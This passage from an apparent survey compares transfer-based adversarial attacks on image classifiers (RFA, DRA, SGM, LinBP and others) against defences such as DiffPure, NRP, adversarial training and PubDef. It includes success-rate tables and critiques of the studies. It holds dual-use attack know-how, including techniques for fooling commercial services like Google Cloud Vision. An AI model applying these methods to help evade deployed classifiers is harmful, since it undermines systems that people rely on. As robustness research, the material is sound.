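The Robust Feature-guided Attack (RFA) uses an adversarially trained surrogate. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions, called mild and strong here. The mild surrogate was trained against perturbations with a Euclidean length of only 0.1, and the strong one against perturbations of up to 8 per pixel.

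The table gives raw success rates in per cent. PGD is the plain iterative attack on the unrefined ResNet-50.

| Target | Clean accuracy | PGD | SGM | LinBP | IAA | DSM | Mild RFA | Strong RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, undefended | 100.0 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 95.7 | 99.1 | 77.7 |
| Inception v3, undefended | 100.0 | 43.6 | 55.4 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 57.3 | 89.2 | 81.1 |
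| Bit-depth reduction | 89.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 97.4 | 98.9 | 81.7 |
| Pixel deflection | 97.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 80.4 |
| Random resizing and padding | 94.1 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 92.6 | 97.9 | 77.5 |
| HGD | 98.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 72.8 |
| NRP | 90.2 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 21.0 |
| DiffPure | 91.7 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 14.9 | 43.8 | 69.4 |
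| Adversarial training | 77.8 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 23.0 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 62.0 |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 81.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 21.2 | 53.4 |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean | 77.0 | 61.2 | 62.2 | 63.8 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 87.3 |

SGM's score on DenseNet-121 looks like an error. At half the budget, SGM beat PGD on the same network by 16 points, and in a separate table in the study, SGM scores 90.3% at the full budget. The researchers also set SGM's decay factor to 0.5, as Wang, Tong and He did, although 0.2 suits ResNets better.

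Zhao and colleagues reported a clear negative correlation between the surrogates' other properties and how well their examples transferred. IAA transferred best, even though its surrogate was the least accurate and had outputs that differed most from the target's. But the correlation depends largely on IAA. LinBP raised transfer by 18 points without changing any of the measured properties, and DSM transferred better than the original network while scoring slightly better on both measures of interpretability. An attacker therefore can't reliably use these properties to choose a surrogate.

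### Filters and HGD

None of the three filters stopped many attacks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that input processing is generally of little use, and suggest that its reputation comes from white-box tests with much smaller perturbations.

The scores are suspiciously high, however. PGD fooled the filtered classifiers on 98% to 100% of images but fooled no undefended target on more than 80%. A filter is unlikely to make a network that much easier to fool. The study doesn't name the classifier behind the filters, but it may have been ResNet-50, the surrogate. SGM's lower score against bit-depth reduction fits this guess, since a refined gradient is less exact for the network it came from. If the classifier was ResNet-50, these rows show that filters fail to protect a network from examples made on it, and they are not evidence about transfer.

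HGD also did badly. The momentum attack (MI) scored 87.5% against it, whereas Wang, Tong and He measured 16.6% with the same surrogate and half the budget. The larger budget can't easily explain this difference, because doubling it on DenseNet-121 raised MI's score only from 67.2% to 85.7%. A difference in the classifier behind HGD seems a more likely explanation.

### Adversarial training

The two classifiers trained with a per-pixel budget of 8 resisted almost every attack, even though the attacks used twice that budget. Their clean error rates are 22.2% and 18.6%, and SGM, LinBP, IAA and DSM each raised them by less than one percentage point. Apart from strong RFA, the most effective attack was the Cross-Domain Attack (CDA), a trained generator, which raised them by at most 4 points.

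Strong RFA gained 40 and 35 points, or about 51% and 43% of the images that the two classifiers had originally labelled correctly. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its robust surrogate, which leads the attack to distort the features that robust networks use. Mild RFA gained less than 3 points, so a small amount of adversarial training in the surrogate was not enough here.

The classifier trained with Euclidean perturbations fared much worse. PGD alone added 38 percentage points to its 23% error rate on clean inputs, likely because PGD's perturbations were about five times as long as those used in training. Their Euclidean length was about 15, calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios.

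### Two targets outside the standard set

PubDef is a classifier trained on transferred examples from 24 public models. Refinement made a large difference against it, with PGD scoring 48.7%, LinBP 89.4% and IAA 95.7%. Its clean error rate was only 4.6%. But PubDef's developers had tested it at a budget of 4, a quarter of the one used here.

The other target was Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service whose architecture and training data the attacker does not know. PGD changed its top label on 55% of images, LinBP on 68%, strong RFA on 77% and IAA on 79%. With only 100 images per attack, each score is uncertain by nearly 10 points either way. The gap between IAA and PGD is too large to be due to chance, but LinBP may not be a real improvement over PGD.

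### NRP and DiffPure

The two purifiers failed against different attacks. Strong RFA and CDA had success rates of 69.4% and 62.0% against DiffPure, but only 21.0% and 3.9% against NRP. Most attacks that did well against NRP did poorly against DiffPure.

The study lists 25 attacks, counting PGD and both versions of RFA. Fourteen scored above 60% against NRP but below 30% against DiffPure. Four (both versions of RFA and two generators) scored above 30% against DiffPure but below 40% against NRP. The other seven did not do well against either.

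Refining the surrogate usually made the attack less effective when the target used NRP. Every refinement except SGM scored below plain PGD, and DSM scored less than half as much as PGD.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the contrast to the texture of the perturbations. Generators tend to produce smooth, large-scale patterns, whereas momentum attacks and input transformations produce finer ones. NRP learned to remove smooth patterns. DiffPure adds random noise to each pixel, which hides fine patterns but leaves smooth ones visible.

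The earlier example of DiffPure's noising step suggests a possible reason. The perturbation there was 0.112, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.447. If the perturbation is smooth, with the same sign across a block of 16 by 16 pixels, averaging the block leaves it at 0.112 but reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.028. The perturbation is then four times as strong as the noise, and the diffusion model may treat it as part of the picture.

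The size of the perturbation does not explain the difference. MI scored only 21.4% against DiffPure, although its root-mean-square change in pixel values was 14.6 levels, close to CDA's 15.7. Smoothness can't be the full explanation either, because two other generators, GAP and BIA, scored 16.8% and 20.0%.

### Do defences overfit?

Zhao and colleagues conclude more broadly that a trained defence is highly robust only to the kind of perturbation used to train it. Their results support this for NRP but not for most of the other trained defences.

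NRP was trained on perturbations that maximise the distance between internal features. The Activation Attack, which also uses only a feature loss, scored 14.7% against it. Three generators scored below NRP's clean error rate of 9.8%, with GAP lowest at 2.0%. After purification, the classifier apparently recognised images with these perturbations more often than clean ones. This could happen if NRP damages images that have no perturbation to remove, or the researchers may have measured clean accuracy under different conditions.

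Other results for NRP fit the texture explanation less well. Three more feature attacks scored between 71.6% and 83.5%. The momentum method MI scored 49.4%, while its close relative PI scored 93.3%. Texture alone can't account for this 44-point gap, because the two methods' perturbations look so alike that a classifier trained to identify the attack often confused PI with other attacks.

HGD is a counterexample. Its developers trained it on single-step and iterative perturbations with budgets of up to 16, but PGD, an iterative attack, still fooled it 84.5% of the time with a budget of 16. HGD might have overfitted to the three networks used to make its training examples, but that would be a different kind of overfitting.

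The results for adversarial training contradict the explanation more directly. The two robust classifiers were trained on PGD examples, yet they resisted feature attacks and generators, which work quite differently. They failed only against strong RFA, which runs PGD on a robust network. Adversarial training is similar, since it runs PGD on a network that is becoming robust. So the attack that beat these classifiers was probably the one most like their training examples.

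DiffPure, as noted earlier, has no adversarial examples to overfit. Its weakness comes from the choice of noise.

### Does DiffPure give false security?

DiffPure's developers had reported that it was more robust to white-box attacks than adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues objected in 2023 that DiffPure gives a false sense of security because it is vulnerable to transfer attacks "within the claimed norm bounds".

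The tests don't establish whether DiffPure fails against perturbations of the size it was designed for. All the attacks on it used a budget of 16, and the study does not state DiffPure's intended budget. Two of the adversarially trained classifiers tested had been trained at 8, and PubDef's developers had tested it at 4. If DiffPure's developers chose its noise level for perturbations of similar size, the attacks used two to four times the intended budget. The researchers point out that RFA's budget was twice the one used in adversarial training, but they make no such allowance for DiffPure.

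Zhao and colleagues repeated the attacks at a budget of 8, but only on undefended networks. The two attacks that had done best against DiffPure became much weaker. On DenseNet-121, CDA's success rate fell from 99.2% to 45.4% and strong RFA's from 77.7% to 22.7%. They attribute strong RFA's drop to its surrogate, which is itself robust to changes of up to 8. Since both attacks often fail on an undefended network at this budget, they are unlikely to do better against DiffPure. Mild RFA, which still succeeded 92.9% of the time, would be a more serious test of DiffPure.

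DiffPure also mislabelled fewer images in total than the plain adversarially trained classifier against 18 of the 25 attacks, mainly because it is more accurate on clean images. Under PGD, for example, it mislabelled 13.1% and the adversarially trained classifier 22.1%. However, the study shows that DiffPure has a serious weakness to certain perturbations at a budget of 16, so its results against plain iterative attacks should not reassure users. It is not yet known whether DiffPure has the same weakness at smaller budgets.

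### Comparing attacks fairly

Zhao and colleagues found that about half of the papers introducing these attacks had compared a combination of a new technique and an old one with the old one alone. For example, the paper on Translation Invariance (TI) tested it together with Diverse Inputs (DI) but never compared the two directly. They argue that some gain is to be expected in such a test because of the extra effort.

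The papers on three later transformations, Scale Invariance (SI), Variance Tuning (VT) and Admix, also used several copies per step for the new method but only one for DI and TI. When Zhao and colleagues gave every method five copies, DI, the oldest of the five methods, had the highest success rate. The table lists the success rates and a measure of input diversity, which is the average change each transformation causes in the network's score for its top label.

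| Transformation | Input diversity | DenseNet-121 (%) | Inception v3 (%) | PubDef (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 0.23 | 99.0 | 69.8 | 85.5 |
| TI | 0.0017 | 96.9 | 63.0 | 78.4 |
| VT | 0.000091 | 95.4 | 67.1 | 79.1 |
| SI | 0.00039 | 93.8 | 61.8 | 70.9 |
| Admix | −0.035 | 86.7 | 53.4 | 63.7 |

The researchers argue that DI performs best because it varies the input most. Their measure of variation is doubtful, since an average of signed changes can be near zero even when individual changes are large. It also ranks VT below SI, although VT transferred better to all three networks.

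The researchers tested Admix without its darkened copies, which supply much of its strength, so the full method might have ranked higher.

Two surrogate refinement methods, IAA and LinBP, beat the input transformation method DI by 14 and 13 points respectively on Inception v3, and by 10 and 4 points on PubDef. The refined surrogates need only one gradient per step, while DI computed five. On the two strongest adversarially trained classifiers, however, the choice of method made no practical difference, as all three scored within 0.2 points of one another.

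Combining attacks from each family with DI or MI from another family left the ranking within each family largely unchanged. An attacker who plans to combine techniques can therefore start with the best refinement. But a stable ranking doesn't measure how much refinement adds to DI, because the order could stay the same even if every refinement added only one point.

### Transfer and visibility

All these attacks used the same limit of 16 per pixel, but some perturbations are much easier to see than others. Zhao and colleagues found that almost all the perturbations were more visible than PGD's, and concluded that visibility tends to rise with transferability.

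The typical change in the table is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different each altered image looks from the original. FID compares the whole set of altered images with the originals. On all three measures, a higher value means a more noticeable change.

| Attack | Success on Inception v3 (%) | Typical change (levels) | LPIPS | FID |
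|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6 | 10.0 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| MI | 55.8 | 14.6 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| DI | 69.8 | 10.2 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| SGM | 55.4 | 10.6 | 0.180 | 40.6 |
| LinBP | 82.8 | 11.5 | 0.196 | 87.9 |
| IAA | 83.9 | 12.1 | 0.205 | 145.2 |
| DSM | 57.3 | 10.2 | 0.177 | 45.9 |
| Mild RFA | 89.2 | 11.2 | 0.185 | 70.1 |
| Strong RFA | 81.1 | 15.1 | 0.226 | 60.3 |

FID shows the strongest link with transfer, partly because it is computed from the internal features of an Inception v3 network. An attack that disrupts Inception v3 will therefore tend to raise FID even if a person notices nothing. The trade-off between transfer and the other two measures, perturbation size and LPIPS, seems looser. DI transferred far better than PGD with almost no increase in either, whereas MI was much more visible than DI and transferred less well. Among the refinements, mild RFA had the highest success rate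 on Inception v3, with only a small increase in size and LPIPS.

Strong RFA, the only attack that beat adversarial training, changed most pixels by nearly the maximum allowed. But its perturbations were smooth, and it preserved the structure of the image better than PGD did, with a structural similarity (SSIM) score of 0.751 compared with 0.714.

The researchers also asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of adversarial images. The students rated the generators' images worst in quality, which matched the measurements. The generator attacks also generally transferred best to undefended networks.

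An attack can also leave a pattern that identifies it. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 24 attacks had produced an image, using 400 examples of each. It was right 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing, and it identified the generators' images perfectly. The fooled classifier's answers can also help identify the attack. For example, it labelled almost every image altered by CDA "harp".

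## Robust surrogates against adversarially trained targets

In the comparison of 23 attacks, only the strong version of the Robust Feature-guided Attack (RFA), which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, greatly reduced the accuracy of the two classifiers trained on per-pixel PGD examples. Researchers had reported in 2021 that robust surrogates help against robust targets, but the early tests allowed much larger perturbations than the targets had been trained on. A later study used the same perturbation limit for the attack and the targets' training, and found much lower success rates. It also suggests that input transformations add little once the surrogate is robust.

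### Robust and non-robust features

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), which introduced RFA, defines a feature as a function that maps an image to a number measuring how strongly some pattern appears in it. Every unit in a network computes a feature. A feature is non-robust if a small perturbation easily changes its value, and robust otherwise. Non-robust features can still be useful. A faint texture, for example, may predict the label well on natural photographs, so ordinary training uses it even though an attacker can easily fake it. Adversarial training penalises reliance on such a feature, because the attacks run during training keep reversing it.

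Suppose three features indicate a dog, and reversing them takes changes of 1, 5 and 12 levels per pixel, respectively. With ideal adversarial training, three networks would use these features as follows.

| Change that reverses the feature (levels) | Ordinary network | Network trained at a budget of 2 | Network trained at a budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used | Ignored | Ignored |
| 5 | Used | Used | Ignored |
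| 12 | Used | Used | Used |

A budget of 16 is enough to reverse any of the three features. But on an ordinary surrogate, the attack mostly changes the first feature, which responds most to a small change, and changing that feature has no effect on a target trained at 8. On a surrogate trained at 8, the attack can lower the score only through the third feature, which the robust target also uses. The resulting image may fail to fool an ordinary target, because the first two features still indicate a dog. No attack with a budget of 4 could fool the network trained at 8. Real adversarial training is less thorough, so some images remain vulnerable even at the budget used in training.

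### How robust the surrogate should be

Springer and colleagues used ten versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and nine trained against perturbations with a Euclidean length of between 0.01 and 5. Spread evenly over an image 224 pixels square, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes each colour value by less than a tenth of a level, and one of length 3 changes it by about two levels. The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps at a budget of 16, with momentum, Diverse Inputs (DI) and Translation Invariance (TI). The researchers tried several loss functions, including the usual cross-entropy and the logit loss, which directly raises the network's raw score for the chosen label.

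The table gives targeted success rates in per cent. The averages, calculated from the published figures, cover eight ordinary convolutional networks. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with written descriptions.

| Surrogate's training | Eight networks, cross-entropy | Eight networks, logit loss | ViT, logit loss | CLIP, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
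| Ordinary | 12.8 | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial, length 0.1 | 53.5 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Adversarial, length 1 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The attack on the ordinary surrogate already combines momentum with two input transformations. Under the logit loss, using a slightly robust surrogate therefore adds 29 points on top of what these techniques achieve together, with the same number of gradients per image. Few earlier papers made this comparison.

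Springer and colleagues found that attack success against convolutional networks peaked at a training length of about 0.1, and that transformers required a more robust surrogate. The peak also depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy, the surrogate trained at 1 beat the one trained at 0.1 on six of the eight convolutional networks.

Success against ordinary targets fell beyond the peak. The researchers suggest that a very robust surrogate ignores many of the features these targets use. To test this, they altered an image, again within a budget of 16, until the surrogate's last feature layer responded to it much as it did to a second, unrelated image. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two images' activations in another network's last feature layer, where 1 means the same pattern of activity.

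| Network | Ordinary surrogate | Length 0.1 | Length 1 | Length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Feature similarity and attack success peak at roughly the same training strengths, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Both measurements depend on perturbations crafted on the same surrogates, so both would improve if slightly robust networks just have smoother gradients that are easier to follow.

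Examples from the ordinary surrogate did not transfer to networks adversarially trained with perturbations of Euclidean length 3, but success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. A perturbation of 16 levels can have a Euclidean length of up to 24, eight times the length used to train the targets.

An attacker who knows nothing about the target therefore has to guess how robust it is. Springer and colleagues propose a compromise between the best surrogates for attacking convolutional networks and for attacking transformers. A compromise that also covers robust targets is harder to find, since in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the surrogate trained at 0.1 added less than 3 points against the per-pixel-trained classifiers.

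### Aligning the surrogate's gradient with the data

In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tune the surrogate without adversarial examples. For their Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA), they assume that networks classify images well if the images resemble the training data and badly if they do not. An untargeted attack should therefore make the image less typical of its class, whichever network is the target.

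Write p(x|y) for the probability density of natural images x with label y. The attack should move the image against the gradient ∇ₓ log p(x|y), but nobody can compute this gradient for real photographs. Zhu and colleagues instead train the surrogate so that the gradient of its own log-probability, log q(y|x), comes close to it. They want to minimise the average squared distance

E ‖∇ₓ log q(y|x) − ∇ₓ log p(x|y)‖²

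Expanding the square gives one term that does not depend on the surrogate, one that the surrogate's gradient determines, and a product of the two gradients that still contains the unknown p. Integration by parts removes p from the product, provided that the density falls to zero far from the data. Apart from a constant, the distance becomes

L = E [ ‖∇ₓ log q(y|x)‖² + 2 · tr(∇ₓ² log q(y|x)) ]

Here tr(∇ₓ²) is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to every colour value.

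A one-pixel example shows why this works. Suppose the pixel's values for a class follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the gradient of the log-density is −x/4. Let the surrogate's log-probability be −½kx² plus a constant. Its gradient is −kx and its second derivative is −k, so the loss L is 4k² − 2k. This is smallest at k = 0.25, where the surrogate's gradient is exactly −x/4. The loss is −0.25 there, compared with 0 for a flat surrogate (k = 0) and 2 for one that is too steep (k = 1).

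Summing all 150,528 second derivatives for a 224 × 224 pixel image would take far too long, so the researchers estimate the sum as vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives and v is a random vector drawn for each image. On average, this estimate equals the exact sum. They then fine-tune the model for 20 epochs to minimise the ordinary classification loss plus 6 times L. Each epoch takes eight hours for ResNet-50 on a single V100 graphics processor, so the fine-tuning takes nearly a week.

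The first part of L penalises steep gradients. The second rewards downward curvature, so the log-probability tends to peak near natural images. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign would not benefit from a smaller gradient alone, but the fine-tuning also changes the gradient's direction. For the same image, perturbations crafted with plain PGD on two different networks were almost uncorrelated, while those crafted on DRA surrogates were clearly more similar.

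This alignment has a cost in accuracy. By Bayes' rule,

∇ₓ log p(x|y) = ∇ₓ log p(y|x) + ∇ₓ log p(x)

A perfectly calibrated classifier would have the gradient ∇ₓ log p(y|x), without the last term. Training the surrogate to match the whole sum therefore conflicts with training it to give correct probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues report that the surrogate's test accuracy falls.

DRA may work partly by making the surrogate slightly robust. Penalising steep gradients makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, as adversarial training does. DRA's targeted perturbations also contain recognisable parts of the chosen class, such as kernels of corn on a tree frog, and Springer and colleagues note that robust networks are known to have interpretable gradients. A comparison with an adversarially trained surrogate would help settle this, but Zhu and colleagues compared their network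 with three other fine-tuned networks that used data augmentation or distillation.

### DRA's results on defended models

DRA raised PGD's success rate from 20.9% to 95.6% against Inception v3 and from 3.8% to 58.5% against a vision transformer, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The next table shows its results against other ResNet-50 networks trained for robustness. Stylized ImageNet replaces the textures in the training photographs, and AugMix trains networks to withstand natural corruptions such as blur. The last two training budgets are presumably on the scale from 0 to 255.

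| Target's training | PGD (%) | MI (%) | SGM (%) | DRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized ImageNet | 34.4 | 57.0 | 49.7 | 98.1 |
| AugMix | 39.6 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 98.3 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean length 0.1 | 12.7 | 46.4 | 37.0 | 98.5 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 per pixel | 3.6 | 27.5 | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial, 1 per pixel | 2.9 | 17.9 | 5.4 | 63.2 |

Errors on clean images can't account for much of the 63.2%, since PGD scored only 2.9% on the same target. Zhu and colleagues compare the 63.2% with the 5.4% of the Skip Gradient Method (SGM), a lead of 58 points. Momentum (MI) scored higher than SGM, and the lead over it is 45 points.

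Some of the baselines look doubtful. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, momentum scored within 0.6 points of PGD on all seven defended targets in the study, although with ResNet-50 it had improved on PGD by as much as 37 points.

The larger problem is that these targets are barely robust. The one trained at a length of 0.1 had the same training strength as RFA's slightly robust surrogate, and the hardest target was trained on perturbations one sixteenth the size of the attack's. Success also fell quickly as training became stronger. Doubling the training budget from 0.5 to 1 cut DRA's success rate by 26 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and halved it, to 33.1%, with DenseNet-201. These results provide little evidence about a classifier trained at 4 or 8.

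In targeted attacks against the hardest target, DRA produced the chosen label on 24.2% of images, compared with 1.2% for the best competing method, a trained generator. In a test of 500 images on Google Cloud Vision, DRA removed the correct label from the labels returned for 86.6% of images and introduced the chosen label for 48.6%. The corresponding figures for PGD were 50.6% and 8.2%.

Zhu and colleagues also combined DRA with other techniques, but tested the combinations only against undefended targets. These averages over eight networks, with adversarial examples again transferred from ResNet-50, are calculated from their figures.

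| Attack | Ordinary surrogate (%) | DRA surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 38.6 | 96.4 |
| MI | 53.1 | 94.4 |
| SGM | 67.9 | 95.4 |
| Scale Invariance | 60.9 | 96.1 |
| DI | 60.0 | 97.3 |

Combining DRA with DI scored 37 points higher than DI alone and one point higher than DRA alone. DRA left little room for a larger gain, but adding the other three techniques lowered the average. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, adding SGM lowered it from 96.5% to 84.9%. The researchers suspect that methods that modify the gradient undo some of the alignment achieved by fine-tuning.

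### Leading defences at a budget of 4

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested transfer attacks on much stronger targets, taken from RobustBench. This public ranking scores robust ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 4 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong white-box attacks. The tests used the same budget and 5,000 images. An attack succeeded if it changed the label the target gave the image, so images the target already misclassified did not automatically count as successes.

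The study describes its scope as 13 attacks and eight defences, though its main results cover 14 attacks and nine models. Ten of the attacks rely on transfer alone:

- Gradient and input methods: MI, DI, TI, Admix and two versions of Variance Tuning.
- Surrogate refinements: SGM, LGV and Ghost Networks, which here rescale the skip connections at random.
- A universal perturbation, meaning a single pattern added to every image.

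The other four attacks query the target. BASES and TREMBA start from surrogates and use the target's outputs to improve the image, while Square and SignFlip use no surrogate.

Three of the targets are ResNets with plain adversarial training. Four are larger networks whose developers added extensive data augmentation and pretraining: the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers Swin-B and Swin-L. The remaining two are a small vision transformer with convolutional layers at its input and an ensemble of one robust and one ordinary network. All the surrogates in this first test were ordinary networks.

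| Target | AutoAttack, white-box (%) | MI (%) | DI (%) | TI (%) | SGM (%) | LGV (%) | BASES, with queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Small vision transformer | 34.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
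| Swin-B | 27.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Ensemble | 25.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |

None of the ten transfer attacks exceeded 3% on any target. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, MI had scored 57.8% and LGV 90.1%. Plain adversarial training was enough to stop them, and the heavier training recipes lowered the rates further. Making a network larger under the same recipe had little effect. Square, which depends on queries and not on a surrogate, did far better, with 16.1% against the robust ResNet-50 and 8.7% against Swin-L. (The study's tables disagree on a few figures. LGV's score against the robust ResNet-50, for example, is 2.9% in one and 1.3% in another, but neither changes the picture.)

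The ensemble ranked second on RobustBench but was easier to fool than the other leading models. MI succeeded against it more often than against the plain robust ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the ensemble's ordinary half, which resembles the attacker's surrogates.

### Matching the surrogate to the target

The researchers then compared an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 surrogate with a robust one of the same architecture. Each cell below gives the success rate (%) with the ordinary surrogate, then with the robust one.

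| Target | MI | DI | TI | Admix | Ghost Networks | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 51.6 / 16.0 | 66.0 / 15.3 | 41.5 / 8.5 | 64.8 / 15.2 | 49.4 / 18.0 | 87.4 / 81.3 |
| ResNet-18, robust | 1.0 / 12.4 | 1.5 / 13.8 | 2.0 / 12.4 | 1.9 / 14.4 | 1.1 / 14.2 | 2.2 / 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 0.6 / 9.7 | 0.9 / 9.7 | 1.2 / 7.3 | 1.0 / 9.1 | 0.5 / 9.2 | 1.1 / 1.6 |
| Swin-L, robust | 0.5 / 8.9 | 0.9 / 8.7 | 1.2 / 6.8 | 0.9 / 8.2 | 0.5 / 8.2 | 1.1 / 1.6 |
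| Ensemble | 2.0 / 7.6 | 2.8 / 7.1 | 2.1 / 5.1 | 2.5 / 7.0 | 1.7 / 6.7 | 2.6 / 4.9 |

Averaged over the eleven attacks, the robust surrogate gained about 6.5 points against the four defended targets and lost 35 against the ordinary one. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' finding that very robust surrogates do worse on ordinary targets. Of the four defended targets, the ensemble is the most vulnerable to most of these attacks when they come from an ordinary surrogate, but the least vulnerable to all of them except LGV when they come from a robust one. This would be expected if the robust surrogate resembles only half of the ensemble.

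Even with full access to Swin-L, AutoAttack succeeds on only 26% of images at this budget. Momentum with a robust surrogate succeeds on 9%, about a third of AutoAttack's rate, compared with a fiftieth for the ordinary surrogate.

To look for the cause, Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each surrogate's input gradient and each target's on 1,000 images. Robust targets had gradients closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the two robust networks differed greatly in size and architecture.

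In the same table, the input transformations add little to a robust surrogate. The study's DI setting includes momentum, and its TI setting includes both momentum and DI, so the first three columns are cumulative. On Swin-L, each addition raises the attack's success rate with the ordinary surrogate (0.5%, 0.9%, 1.2%) but lowers it with the robust one (8.9%, 8.7%, 6.8%). Admix does slightly worse than MI, despite computing 15 times as many gradients. DI and Admix help the robust surrogate only on ResNet-18, by 1 to 2 percentage points.

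One possible explanation is that transformations mainly stop an attack from exploiting fine patterns peculiar to the surrogate, and a robust surrogate is already insensitive to most of these. Zhao and colleagues found that strong RFA's perturbations were already smooth, so TI's extra blur may remove useful detail. Both explanations are guesses, and the results come from a budget of 4. TI did help in tests by Wu and colleagues, but those attacks used ordinary surrogates and a budget of 16.

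LGV hardly benefits from a robust surrogate because its further training at a high learning rate destroys the robustness. In a test of ten networks produced this way, AutoAttack fooled every network on every image. Ghost Networks, which do not change the weights, kept an average robust accuracy of 51.5%. LGV in effect turned the robust surrogate back into an ordinary one, which also explains its 81.3% against the ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker combining two refinements should therefore check that the second does not undo the first.

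BASES with robust surrogates had the highest success rate against Swin-L, at 12.6%. BASES queries the target, and its surrogates included Swin-B, which the same developers had trained by the same recipe as Swin-L. An attacker facing an unfamiliar system would not usually have a surrogate so similar to the target.

### Training budgets and attack budgets

The reported success of robust surrogates varies widely with how far the attack exceeds the target's training budget. Zhu and colleagues attacked their hardest target at 16 times its training budget and fooled it on 63% of images. Zhao and colleagues attacked at twice the training budget, and strong RFA fooled the targets on about half of the images they had originally classified correctly. Djilani and colleagues used robust surrogates only at a budget of 4, the level at which RobustBench scores the targets, and their transfer attacks stayed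 below 15%. The targets and surrogates also differ in other ways, so comparing these results does not isolate the effect of the budget.

A larger perturbation budget does not make an ordinary surrogate effective against adversarially trained targets. Djilani and colleagues also ran their first set of attacks at budgets of 8 and 16.

| Attack from an ordinary surrogate | Budget 4 (%) | Budget 8 (%) | Budget 16 (%) |
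|---|---|---|---|
| MI on robust ResNet-50 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| TI on robust ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| LGV on robust ResNet-50 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| MI on Swin-L | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| TI on Swin-L | 1.1 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| LGV on Swin-L | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

Even with a budget of 16, more than 90% of the examples failed against Swin-L, and running five times as many steps changed the success rates by no more than about 3 percentage points. TREMBA, which trains a generator on surrogates and then queries the target, had a success rate of 32.7% on the robust ResNet-50 and 16.4% on Swin-L. A robust surrogate with a budget of 16 is the combination most likely to succeed without queries. Testing it on Swin-L would show how much of that network's resistance depends on the budget being small.

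The appropriate budget depends on the purpose of the test. Adversarial training at a budget of 4 is not designed to protect against changes of 16, so an attack that succeeds at 16 does not show that the defence fails against the changes it was trained to resist. However, someone trying to get an image past a real classifier can exceed the training budget as long as the changes don't attract notice.

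*PubDef* (2023) argues that existing system-level defences cannot prevent transfer attacks from public models, and designs a defence that aims to be as robust to them as possible with only a minimal loss of clean accuracy. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the resulting classifier made far fewer mistakes on clean images than the adversarially trained ones.

In those tests, PubDef was vulnerable to refinement, which raised the attack success rate well above that of plain PGD. This is probably because PubDef trains against attacks from public models, and a refined public model is no longer exactly the one the defender expected. Adversarial training is less exposed to this problem because its training examples come from the network being trained.

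## Forward Propagation Refinement on vision transformers

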